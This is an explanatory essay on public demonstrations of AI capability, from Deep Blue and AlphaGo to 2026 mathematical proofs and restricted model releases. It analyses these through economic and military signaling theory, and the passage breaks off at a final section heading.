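# Public demonstrations of AI capability and what they signal

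## What a capability demonstration is and how the practice developed

In a capability demonstration, an AI developer tries to show the public what its system can do. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue played the world chess champion in front of the world's press. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a 90-year-old problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Developers rarely state their purpose as plainly as OpenAI did in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which says the company wanted to report on the progress of its models and had no intention of claiming the problem's million-dollar prize.

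A demonstration is a kind of signal, an observable act from which others infer something that the sender knows and they do not. A developer has a fair idea of how good its system is. Rivals, governments, investors and customers know much less, so they draw conclusions from what the developer chooses to show. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses the development and release of language models as one of three case studies in a policy brief on signaling. It advises leaders to think about how they reveal a capability as well as whether they do. CSET also notes that some signals are unintentional. Demonstrations are deliberate, but rumors and leaks carry information too. For example, OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumor that someone had resolved two famous problems.

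An ordinary product release lets people try the system on their own work, so many unsympathetic testers soon check the developer's claims. A demonstration supplies evidence about the system and may come without access to it. The two often coincide, because a company that launches a model usually publishes test scores on the same day, but either can happen without the other. Developers update models quietly, without a demonstration. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

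A safety evaluation tests whether a system could do serious harm or behaves in ways its developer does not want. The results go first to the people who decide whether and how to deploy the system. The same experiment can serve as both an evaluation and a demonstration. If a model breaks into a test computer, the safety team can treat the session log as a warning, and the developer can use it to advertise the model's programming ability. If the model fails, an evaluator can still report the useful finding that it could not do something dangerous, while a developer who was attempting a demonstration has nothing to announce, and usually nobody hears of it.

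Evaluations can also turn into demonstrations. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company came upon its disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, while evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI published the disproof in May 2026.

### The forms and what they leave out of sight

Six forms cover nearly all the demonstrations that have drawn wide attention.

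| Form | Usual sender | Main audience | What the audience cannot see for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match against a champion | A research group inside a large company | The press and the general public | Practice games, and how the system would do under other rules or against other opponents |
| Competition entry | An AI developer, with or without the organizers' agreement | Researchers and rival developers | The computing power behind the entry, and contests that the developer tried and never mentioned |
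| Benchmark announcement | A developer launching a model | Customers, rivals, investors | How much the testing conditions helped, whether the model met the questions in training, and which tests the developer left out |
| Launch event or video | Executives and product staff | Customers, investors, the press | Rehearsals, failed takes and edits |
| Restricted release | A developer that gives a model only to selected users | Governments, large companies, rivals | The model itself, and much of the evidence about it |
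| Published research result | A developer's researchers | An academic field, then rivals and the press | Failed attempts, human guidance, and often the model |

Selective disclosure means publishing successes while keeping failures private. It need not be dishonest. OpenAI, for example, openly called its August 2026 mathematics release a selection of ten results. For a much larger release in October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced both the results and statistics on how many problems the company had attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) could therefore report in *On mass-produced math* that the results covered 372 of about 4,000 problems given to the model. They also noted that OpenAI supplied its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

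Other things stay hidden even when anyone can inspect the result. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Outsiders have no such way to check what went into the model. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems with the help of OpenAI's software. Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and reports getting no answer. OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also says that de-identified data from the sessions is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

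In a restricted release, only part of the audience can test the model directly. Roughly 50 organizations could run Mythos Preview in the first weeks, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Everyone else had to judge the model from test scores, the partners' remarks and technical details of some software flaws that developers had already patched.

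### Benchmarks, test setups, elicitation and internal models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare models. Anthropic used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skill, to show the gap between Mythos Preview and its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The headline score is the single figure a developer puts forward in an announcement.

A score depends heavily on which tasks go into the set. OpenAI's internal model solved up to nearly 48% of a selected group of open mathematical problems, almost three times the best result of the company's GPT-6 Astra, according to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's note on one of OpenAI's charts. The October release works out at 372 problems in 4,000, or about 9%. By Leech and colleagues' count OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, which brings the rate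 of complete solutions down to about 6%. The model had hardly got worse in a month. It faced different problems, and probably had a different amount of computing time for each. (Leech and colleagues were still deeply impressed, and reasonably so, since these were major open problems.)

The test setup, or harness, is the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget used to test a model. For the Navier–Stokes proof, on the order of 10,000 agents ran at once. An agent is a model that acts on its own over many steps, and these could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. In the October release, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells. Reports tend to describe both as things "the model" did, but the October figure is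 a better guide to what a single customer might one day get from such a model.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. OpenAI's staff did a lot of this in the Navier–Stokes run. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that solutions to the equations always stay smooth, and others to look for a case where they break down. After the agents solved a related question, the staff moved more of them onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them among the groups.

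Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a low score from an outside tester may reflect the tester's skill more than the model's ability. Heavy elicitation creates the opposite problem, because it is hard to tell how much of the performance depends on the developer's team.

An internal model is one that a developer uses but has not released. OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It had begun training the model on August 28, eleven days before the announcement. By September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6 the company was still working toward releasing it. During those weeks the public could read what the model had written but could not ask it questions.

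### From Deep Blue to the proofs of 2026

- **May 1997.** Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in New York, as the company history in IBM's *Deep Blue* relates.
- **March 2016.** AlphaGo, a program by Google's research company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul.
- **February 2019.** OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 and held back the full version, citing the danger of misuse, until November of that year.
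- **November 2022.** OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web free of charge, and members of the public produced most of the demonstrations themselves.
- **July 2025.** Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and restricted the model to selected organizations.
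- **September to November 2026.** OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution and then results on hundreds of other open problems, and on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central question about prime numbers, made with AI.

The Riemann proof is a borderline case, because it counts as a demonstration by Anthropic only if the company meant it as one. The Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof within a day and congratulated Alpöge personally in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Outsiders will draw conclusions about Anthropic's models whatever the company intended.

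### What the senders have to sell

The early demonstrations came from research groups that had little to sell or did not plan to sell the system they were demonstrating. IBM retired Deep Blue to the Smithsonian after its match against Garry Kasparov. DeepMind never sold AlphaGo, and OpenAI had no commercial product when it announced GPT-2.

Deep Blue ran on the RS/6000 SP2, then IBM's newest supercomputer, so its chess matches had some connection to a product. The reference publisher EBSCO judges that winning one game against Kasparov in February 1996 more than justified IBM's sponsorship. The win made the front pages of major American newspapers, even though the machine lost the match. IBM still credits Deep Blue's design with later uses in finance, data mining and drug research. Publicity was clearly part of the return from the beginning, though chess probably had little effect on how most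 shareholders valued the company.

Today the system demonstrated is usually the product or a preview of it. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview in its announcement at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, for participants who had used up their share of $100 million in free credits. OpenAI presented the Navier–Stokes result partly as a guide to what people should expect from its upcoming models.

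Such previews make sense because the systems are now general. IBM's team prepared Deep Blue for the rematch by hiring more grandmasters and improving its databases of chess endgames, so a bank could learn very little from the outcome about its own problems. When a general-purpose model does something remarkable, every customer can guess what it might do for them. The guess may be poor, since skill at proving theorems doesn't necessarily carry over to handling insurance claims.

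The companies giving these demonstrations are also raising money. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to list their shares, released new flagship models and published warnings that AI was advancing too fast, all within two weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had valued itself at $852 billion in March, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

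On November 19, Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale in history, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had set the previous record of $75 billion five months earlier.

Alpöge released the Riemann proof one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, though the closeness of the dates is not evidence that anyone planned it. A demonstration now bears on the company's share price, whatever audience the company had in mind, because its valuation depends on how good its models are and how good people expect them to become.

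Developers have also begun to influence how audiences receive their results. Before the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its latest manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to work through them. This is probably a sincere response to complaints from academics, but it also means that OpenAI picks who leads the examination of its own work.

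Anyone assessing a new announcement therefore needs to work out how the developer chose and produced what it is showing, which of the rivals, officials and investors watching will act on it and how, and how far it misleads them. An announcement can mislead by making the system look better than it is or, when a company withholds its best model, by showing too little.

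## What makes a demonstration believable

A developer gains from looking capable whether or not it is, so its audience has to judge how easily a less capable developer could have given the same demonstration. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and salesmen, and military analysts have studied a version involving secret weapons. Most of the economics applies to AI companies, but some of the military advice fits them poorly.

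### Why a public loss has to hurt

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell good workers from weak ones before hiring them. In his main example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and good workers are worth 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but *y* units of it cost a weak worker *y* and a good worker only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everybody else. Weak workers skip education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and good workers get *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2, so the employer can then sort the workers perfectly by their education.

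The sorting depends on the difference between the two costs. If education cost everyone the same, either everyone would find it worth buying or nobody would, and the employer would learn nothing. So a signal is informative only if it costs more for those who lack the quality, however expensive it is.

A public match can be a believable demonstration of strength if only strong developers expect to gain from entering. Suppose a strong developer wins with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3. The audience takes any winner to be strong, a reputation for strength is worth 10, and a public loss carries a penalty of 5. The strong developer's expected gain from entering is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. The weak developer's is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so it doesn't enter. The penalty is the same for both, but the weak developer would incur it seven times as often. With these probabilities,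 any penalty between about 4.3 and 90 leads the strong developer to enter and the weak one to stay out.

These sums assume that the audience gives no credit just for entering. Such credit would make entering less informative. Suppose people reasoned that only a strong developer would dare to enter, and so forgave the loser. A weak developer would then collect its 10 win or lose, and expect 6.5 after penalties. It would therefore enter too, and the audience's reasoning would no longer hold. The penalty for losing would have to exceed about 14 to keep a weak developer out.

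Without the penalty, the weak developer expects to gain 3 from entering, so both developers enter. If the audience starts with even odds, a win raises the probability that the developer is strong from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if each developer makes five attempts in secret and announces only a success, the strong one is almost certain to have a success to announce, and the weak one has one 83% of the time. An announcement then leaves the audience only about 55% sure that the developer is strong, or 51% if each developer makes ten secret attempts.

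Failures provided most of the information about whether a developer was strong. A developer that won all five attempts is more than 99% likely to be strong, while one that won exactly once in five has about a 0.1% chance of being strong. Both could truthfully announce that their system had won, so it mattered that OpenAI said how many problems it had tried when it published its October 2026 mathematics results.

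Spence also found that signals can waste effort or stop working. Raising the education threshold *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 makes good workers get more education without improving the sorting. In another equilibrium (a set of beliefs and choices that keep confirming each other), employers assume that anyone without a diploma is a bad worker, so everyone gets one and employers learn nothing from it. The table of test scores published with a model launch has probably moved partway toward this, because omitting it would look suspicious but including it hardly sets a developer apart.

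### Talk and silence

Many claims take no money, effort or risk to make. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much this "cheap talk" can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and the two want slightly different things.

Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each developer wants the audience's estimate to be ten points too high. If the audience believed exact figures, every developer would add ten, and the audience would soon stop believing them. Vaguer claims can remain believable. If developers can say only "below 30" or "above 30", the audience estimates 15 or 65, the midpoints of those ranges. A developer at exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Every other developer does better by sending the true message.

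Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions the outcome always takes this form, with the speaker in effect reporting only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Talk can convey more as the two sides' preferences become more alike. In the example, once developers want to exaggerate by 25 points or more, their claims convey no information. A company selling a model usually wants customers to think as well of it as possible, so a phrase like "the world's most capable model" shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the model.

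*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most other theories of direct communication assume the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. This assumption fits a developer whose results outsiders can check fairly well, and it makes silence informative. If developers' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every developer kept quiet, the audience would guess 50 for each, and everyone above 50 would gain by publishing. Silence would then imply an average of 25, so everyone above 25 would publish, and so on until only the very worst had a reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

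*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose what they know. Buyers who hear that a box holds at least six apples infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, the seller does best to tell them everything. The argument requires claims that a third party can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check.

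*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. The result depends on a demanding condition, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer has time for only a few of the data, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Readers of OpenAI's ten selected results in August should have made the same assumption about whatever the company left out.

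In that version, the buyer still knows how many pieces of data exist. Milgrom suggested that a model in which the number is hidden would be a promising way to study concealment, but did not explore it. AI usually fits this second case, because outsiders seldom know how many tests a developer ran.

Unravelling also stops early when publishing can harm the developer. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) discusses the "proprietary cost" of product information, which reaches competitors as well as shareholders. A developer with a fairly good result may keep quiet to avoid helping rivals, so the audience can no longer assume that silence means the worst possible result.

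Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that competitors could not use. One answer is that investors do not know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none. The table applies each idea to the scale from 0 to 100.

| What the audience knows | Who publishes | How the audience rates silence |
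|---|---|---|
| Every developer has a result and can publish it free of charge | Everyone above 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs the developer 10 points by helping rivals | Everyone above 20 | 10 |
| Publishing is free, but half of developers have no result yet | Everyone with a result above about 41 | About 41 |

In the second row, a developer with quality 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or not. In the third, the silent group includes both developers with no result, whose quality averages 50, and developers hiding poor results. If only a tenth of developers had no result, the cutoff would fall to about 24. An audience therefore learns more from silence when it knows a test took place.

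Internal models make it hard to draw conclusions from a company's silence. In the week before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, nobody outside the company could have done so, because they had no way of knowing the model existed.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they predicted receivers' reactions accurately. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Investors and officials have more at stake and may do better, but they rarely get clear feedback about undisclosed tests.

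### Four kinds of costly signal

The policy brief that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote for CSET sorts costly signals into four kinds. It is more about government and company promises than displays of skill, so the scheme needs some adaptation to cover demonstrations, and it fits some better than others.

**Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models. Announcing a match in advance is one such commitment. Once DeepMind had agreed to play Lee Sedol in public, it could not quietly withdraw or hide a defeat.

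**Sunk costs** are ones the sender pays at the outset. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities. The computing time behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was also a sunk cost, but on its own it mostly shows that OpenAI has a lot of computing power. The amount of computing is informative only alongside the result, and using less is more impressive because a stronger model should need less to find the same proof.

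**Installment costs** fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems. A developer incurs them by keeping a model open to the public, since every public failure does some damage to its reputation and a weak model fails more often. Free access is a weaker signal than it looks. Anthropic's free credits for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have cost the company less if the model had been useless, because participants would have left them unspent.

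**Reducible costs** are paid up front, but the sender can recover them over time. CSET cites investment in more interpretable models as an example. Spending heavily on demonstrating a model just before it goes on sale is similar. The developer recovers the money if customers try the model and keep paying for it, so a developer with a poor model should expect to recover less.

CSET warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. This matters because an audience can easily misjudge the penalty. If the penalty for a public loss is actually 2 instead of 5, the weak developer in the match example expects to gain 1.6 from entering, so it will enter. People who believe the penalty is 5 will take its lucky wins as proof of strength. Results from a rich company that can easily absorb a defeat are harder to interpret than results from a small one that has staked its reputation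 on the outcome.

Displays of skill differ from promises more fundamentally in that they concern ability rather than intentions. CSET defines a costly signal by what a sender would lose by backing down or failing to keep its word. That definition suits intentions, which nobody can inspect and which may change quickly. Most theory about deterrence has also dealt with intentions. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), an article on small troop deployments, observes that scholars and policymakers focused much more on a defender's willingness to carry out a threat than on its ability to do so.

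A developer can sometimes demonstrate a current ability directly. Nobody can produce a correct solution to a famous open problem without some means of solving it, so the audience need not consider what the developer would lose by lying. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. A computer-checked proof is very hard to fake. It shows that someone at the company, with some amount of help and computing, solved the problem at least once. The audience must still trust the developer about reliability, cost and the human contribution, so the developer's incentives matter for those claims.

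Skill is also weak evidence of a developer's intentions. Rosenstock points out that people can interpret the same public signal differently, and that a company cannot choose which of its visible actions they will treat as evidence of its ethics. A customer and an official who hear that a model broke into a test computer learn something about its ability, but neither learns whether the developer will be careful with it. They would need other evidence, such as a commitment that the developer has made sacrifices to keep.

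### What states show and what they hide

Military planners who build something in secret also have to choose whether to reveal it. In *Selective Disclosure* (2020), Mahnken, who has worked on strategy in the US Defense Department, quotes President Reagan's science adviser as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a secret one. The Soviet Union built an automatic system for nuclear retaliation but told nobody about it for some time, during which it could not deter an attack.

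States also demonstrate strength without staging anything. In a September 2021 War on the Rocks article about how a US withdrawal might damage the country's credibility, Montgomery cautioned that optimists may underestimate how much past operations shape expectations of future performance. He was concerned with perceptions of military power and effectiveness, which can suffer even if nobody doubts a country's resolve. On this view, any operation that others can watch, whether or not it succeeds, is a capability demonstration.

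Spence wrote that signaling costs do for job seekers what a reputation for reliable signals does for people who are more prominent in their markets. AI developers announce something every few months and expect to continue, so an exaggeration that outsiders expose makes later announcements less believable. Even a claim that is easy to make therefore carries some risk. This restraint probably weakens when a company badly needs money now, since it may care less about whether people believe it later.

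Scholars disagree about why visible military action works. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* contrasts theories in which it commits leaders politically with theories in which it shifts the balance of power. A similar distinction applies to AI. A published proof changes what people believe about a developer, while a released model also gives its users new abilities. An observer may struggle to tell whether a rival is reacting to the change in beliefs or to the new abilities.

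*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) gives the main account of when states reveal secret weapons. A state has to reveal a capability to impress an adversary with it, but doing so may let the adversary find a way around it. Most earlier writers concluded that states have little reason to reveal their capabilities. Green and Long argue that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime rivalry, because impressing others can benefit a state for years before any fighting starts.

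Green and Long expect a state's decision to reveal or hide a military capability to depend on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. A navy with several ways of tracking submarines can reveal one and still rely on the others if an adversary counters it. Revealing a capability also carries little risk if the adversary has no good countermeasure or would take years to build one. States should therefore reveal capabilities that they can replace and opponents cannot easily counter, and hide those that are irreplaceable and easy to defeat. Green and Long tested this on Cold War efforts to track missile submarines and found that the case matched their predictions.

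Reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) objected that a state can reveal only part of a capability. For example, it can prove that it can hit a ship from a given distance and keep the details of the missile secret. He also recalled the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War fleets. Soviet ships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, but American ships were better, even though they kept their missiles inside the hull and looked dull. Observers who cannot test a system tend to judge it by what they can see.

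Secrecy also causes practical problems. Mahnken describes an early machine gun that the French army developed in the 1860s. The army kept the gun so secret that it had few chances to work out how to use the weapon, which made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. An AI model that only its developer has used may have a milder form of this problem, because nobody has tried it on jobs the developer did not think of.

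Mahnken uses "selective disclosure" in a different sense from hiding one's failures. He means revealing a capability in order to provoke a reaction, ideally an expensive and useless one. A state might show off a real new weapon, a technical dead end that it hopes a rival will follow, or an aging system from which it wants some last value. It might even hint at a weapon that does not exist. Before revealing anything, he suggests, leaders should consider:

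- how much the rival cares about the capability;
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react;
- how quickly the rival could counter it;
- how much effort that would take;
- how soon the revealing state could take its own next step.

He adds that a state with a record of hiding weapons and then revealing them may gain a reputation for having more. The leading AI companies now have a similar reputation. After several announcements about unreleased models, people reasonably assume that there is always another one, and this assumption helps a developer even when it is false.

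### When rivals can copy the method

In Green and Long's account, the adversary responds with a countermeasure that makes the original weapon less useful. An AI company's rival usually responds by building a similar model. The first model is still just as good at mathematics, but its owner can charge less for it. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, discusses the risk that revealed technology will spread, which is the more relevant danger for AI companies.

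Applying the two variables mechanically would lead AI companies to keep quiet, because their rivals have skilled staff and enormous amounts of computing, and may need very little information. A competitor only has to learn that something can be done to know where to spend its money. A rumor was enough to start OpenAI on Navier–Stokes.

AI companies constantly demonstrate their models because they gain less from keeping them secret. A company can use a secret model for its own research, but it cannot sell the model, use it to raise money or recruit people who want to work on it. An army, by contrast, can get full value from a weapon kept secret until it is used. Secrecy also protects a model less than it protects a submarine that has to stay hidden for twenty years, if competitors are likely to catch up within a few months.

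A company can publish a result to show what its model can do, while keeping the model itself in-house. A mathematical proof suits this especially well, because anyone can check it without learning how to train the system that produced it. Training methods are harder to keep secret once a product is released, because competitors can use and study it as much as they like.

A developer with a better model already in training gives up little by showing the current one, so a willingness to show a lot may be a sign that a stronger model is coming. But a company with only one good idea may also show a lot if it is about to ask investors for money. An outsider would have to look at the company's finances to guess which explanation is right.

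Mahnken's dead ends and imaginary weapons apply least well to AI companies. A government can deceive a foreign ministry and accept some confusion at home. A company's announcement reaches rivals, customers and shareholders at once, so the company cannot fool its rivals without also misleading its customers and shareholders, and customers will find out when they try the product. Mahnken also counts provoking a rival as a success, whereas in formal models of races a provoked rival can be part of the danger.

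The military reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI models that find software flaws. A flaw is valuable to an attacker only until someone fixes it, and publishing the details may lead to a fix or help another attacker before then. The developer has to choose between proving the model's ability now and waiting for the repairs. While the developer waits, the audience has to rely mostly on the developer's word.

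## Matches and competitions: how developers choose the contest

When a machine beats a champion in public, nobody has to take the developer's word for the result. But the developer chose the game, usually after seeing how well its system played in private, and normally had a say in the rules.

### Why chess, Go, Dota and the Olympiad

In a 1950 paper on programming computers to play chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon gave most of the reasons for choosing the game. Its moves and goal are clearly defined, it is neither trivial nor impossibly hard, people generally believe that playing it well takes thought, and its step-by-step structure suits a digital machine. IBM's history of Deep Blue describes chess as ideal for experiments because it poses hard problems under simple rules. Chess also had a world champion whom many newspaper readers could name. From 1980, the Fredkin Prize offered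 $100,000 to the makers of the first program to beat a world champion.

After 1997 another win at chess would have impressed few people. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo opens by saying that Go had long been seen as the hardest classic game for AI, because it has so many possible positions and judging who is ahead is so difficult. Go also suited DeepMind's methods. The researchers trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, then had the program improve by playing against itself.

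OpenAI picked Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can only partly see. OpenAI said in 2018 that such games capture more of the messiness of the real world than chess or Go. It later added that it had wanted a problem that seemed out of reach for existing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Dota 2 had professional teams and large prizes. Its publisher also provided an interface that let a program read the state of the game directly, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 180 years of play every day.

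OpenAI had its method before it chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as a test. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said it had developed techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, and that Olympiad proofs, which run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, were "the perfect challenge" for them. The commentary *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reproduces his statement.

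Developers say less about the chance to rehearse, but they have all used it. IBM's team practiced against grandmasters, and OpenAI's programmers tested their 2026 contest entry on earlier contests. OpenAI attempted the 2025 Olympiad problems only after its model had done well on related tasks, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). If rehearsals go badly, the developer can wait a year or choose another game without the public hearing about it. Several public defeats came when the live conditions differed from those the system had practiced under.

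### Deep Blue and the rematch that never came

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. For the 1997 rematch, he and IBM agreed on six games at normal tournament speed, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. The terms allowed IBM's team to adjust the program between games. The team could study all of Kasparov's published games, but the terms did not require IBM to show him the machine's practice games.

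Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that shut down his counterplay, which he did not believe a computer would do. He resigned, and analysts soon found what looked like a forced draw in the final position. Kasparov hinted that a person had intervened and asked for the machine's logs. IBM denied it, refused to hand the logs over during the match, and published them later. The next three games were draws. Kasparov then made a mistake in the opening of the sixth game and lost in 19 moves.

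IBM took a risk, since a second defeat or a crash would have happened in front of the same reporters. The score was beyond dispute, but six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. Two equal players who draw half their games, as these two did, would each win a six-game match about 39% of the time.

More games would have helped, but IBM declined when Kasparov asked for a rematch. The refusal is understandable, since IBM already had the publicity from its win and a rematch could only confirm that win or cast doubt on it. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the machine's chess chips, left the company with a license to the design and tried unsuccessfully to arrange another match himself.

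### AlphaGo, in private, in public and in disguise

DeepMind took fewer chances by holding its match in private, so it could have chosen not to disclose a loss. In October 2015 it invited Fan Hui, the European Go champion, to London, where AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster speed, which DeepMind also reported. DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win on January 27, 2016, the day its paper appeared in *Nature*.

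The match against Lee Sedol in March was different because all the terms were public beforehand. The two sides had agreed to play five games whatever the score, with two hours of thinking time per player and a $1 million prize. Lee had studied the games against Fan and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but those games were five months old and AlphaGo had been training since. It won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had not predicted. The program misjudged its position for several turns, played some visibly bad moves and lost. By then it had won the match, so the loss did DeepMind little harm, and the 4–1 score may even have made the event more convincing.

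Five games are still a small sample, since a program exactly as strong as Lee would have beaten him by at least 4–1 about 19% of the time. At the end of December 2016, accounts named Magister and Master began playing fast games on two Asian Go servers against many of the world's best professionals, including Ke Jie, then ranked first. They won all 60. On January 4 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, revealed that both were a new version of AlphaGo. The anonymous games were far better evidence of strength than the match in Seoul. They also carried much less risk, because DeepMind could have closed the accounts if the games had gone badly. DeepMind then scheduled a public match with Ke in May 2017, won it 3–0 and retired the program. Even 60 wins could not rule out serious weaknesses in AlphaGo, and researchers later found some in other strong Go programs.

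In December 2018 AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, beat two professionals 5–0 each in private. The following month DeepMind showed recordings of those games and then staged one live game against one of the two, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. In the recorded games against him, AlphaStar could see everything visible on the map at once. For the live game, DeepMind used a newer version that had to move a camera as a human does, and Komincz won. Later in 2019 DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public ladder, under tighter limits on its speed and view, and it finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

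### OpenAI Five and the small print

In June 2018, OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five, a system that played a much simpler version of Dota 2 than professionals do. Both teams had to use the same five heroes, out of more than a hundred, and the rules banned several important items and tactics. Each side also had five indestructible couriers to deliver supplies. OpenAI dropped restrictions as training allowed. By early August, teams could choose from 18 heroes, and the system beat a group of strong former professionals and commentators 2–1, losing the last game after the audience picked the system's heroes.

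Later that month OpenAI took the system to The International, the game's world championship, in Vancouver. OpenAI had only recently replaced the five couriers with a single one that opponents could kill. The system lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and then to a group of Chinese star players, in front of an arena crowd and a large online audience. OpenAI had committed to those games in advance, so the losses were public.

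For its next attempt, in April 2019, OpenAI staged its own event in San Francisco and invited OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI had good reason to be confident, since this version of its system had won 99.9% of its test games against the one that lost in Vancouver. The system beat OG 2–0, with heroes limited to a pool of 17. This was the first time an AI had beaten professionals at an esports game on a live stream. OpenAI said that its system and AlphaStar had both previously beaten good professionals in private but then lost to them live.

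Two wins are weak evidence, because an equally strong team would win both games a quarter of the time. A few days later, OpenAI let anyone play the system over a long weekend. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. According to OpenAI's paper, human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before play began, and OpenAI counted them as wins. Without them, the figure is still 99.0%. But 29 teams beat the system, some more than once. OG had one afternoon to look for a weakness, whereas the public could keep coming back and copy whatever had worked for others. Open play was therefore a better test of how strong the system was and how a determined opponent might beat it, though only in the 17-hero version of the game.

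### The same score, marked by different people

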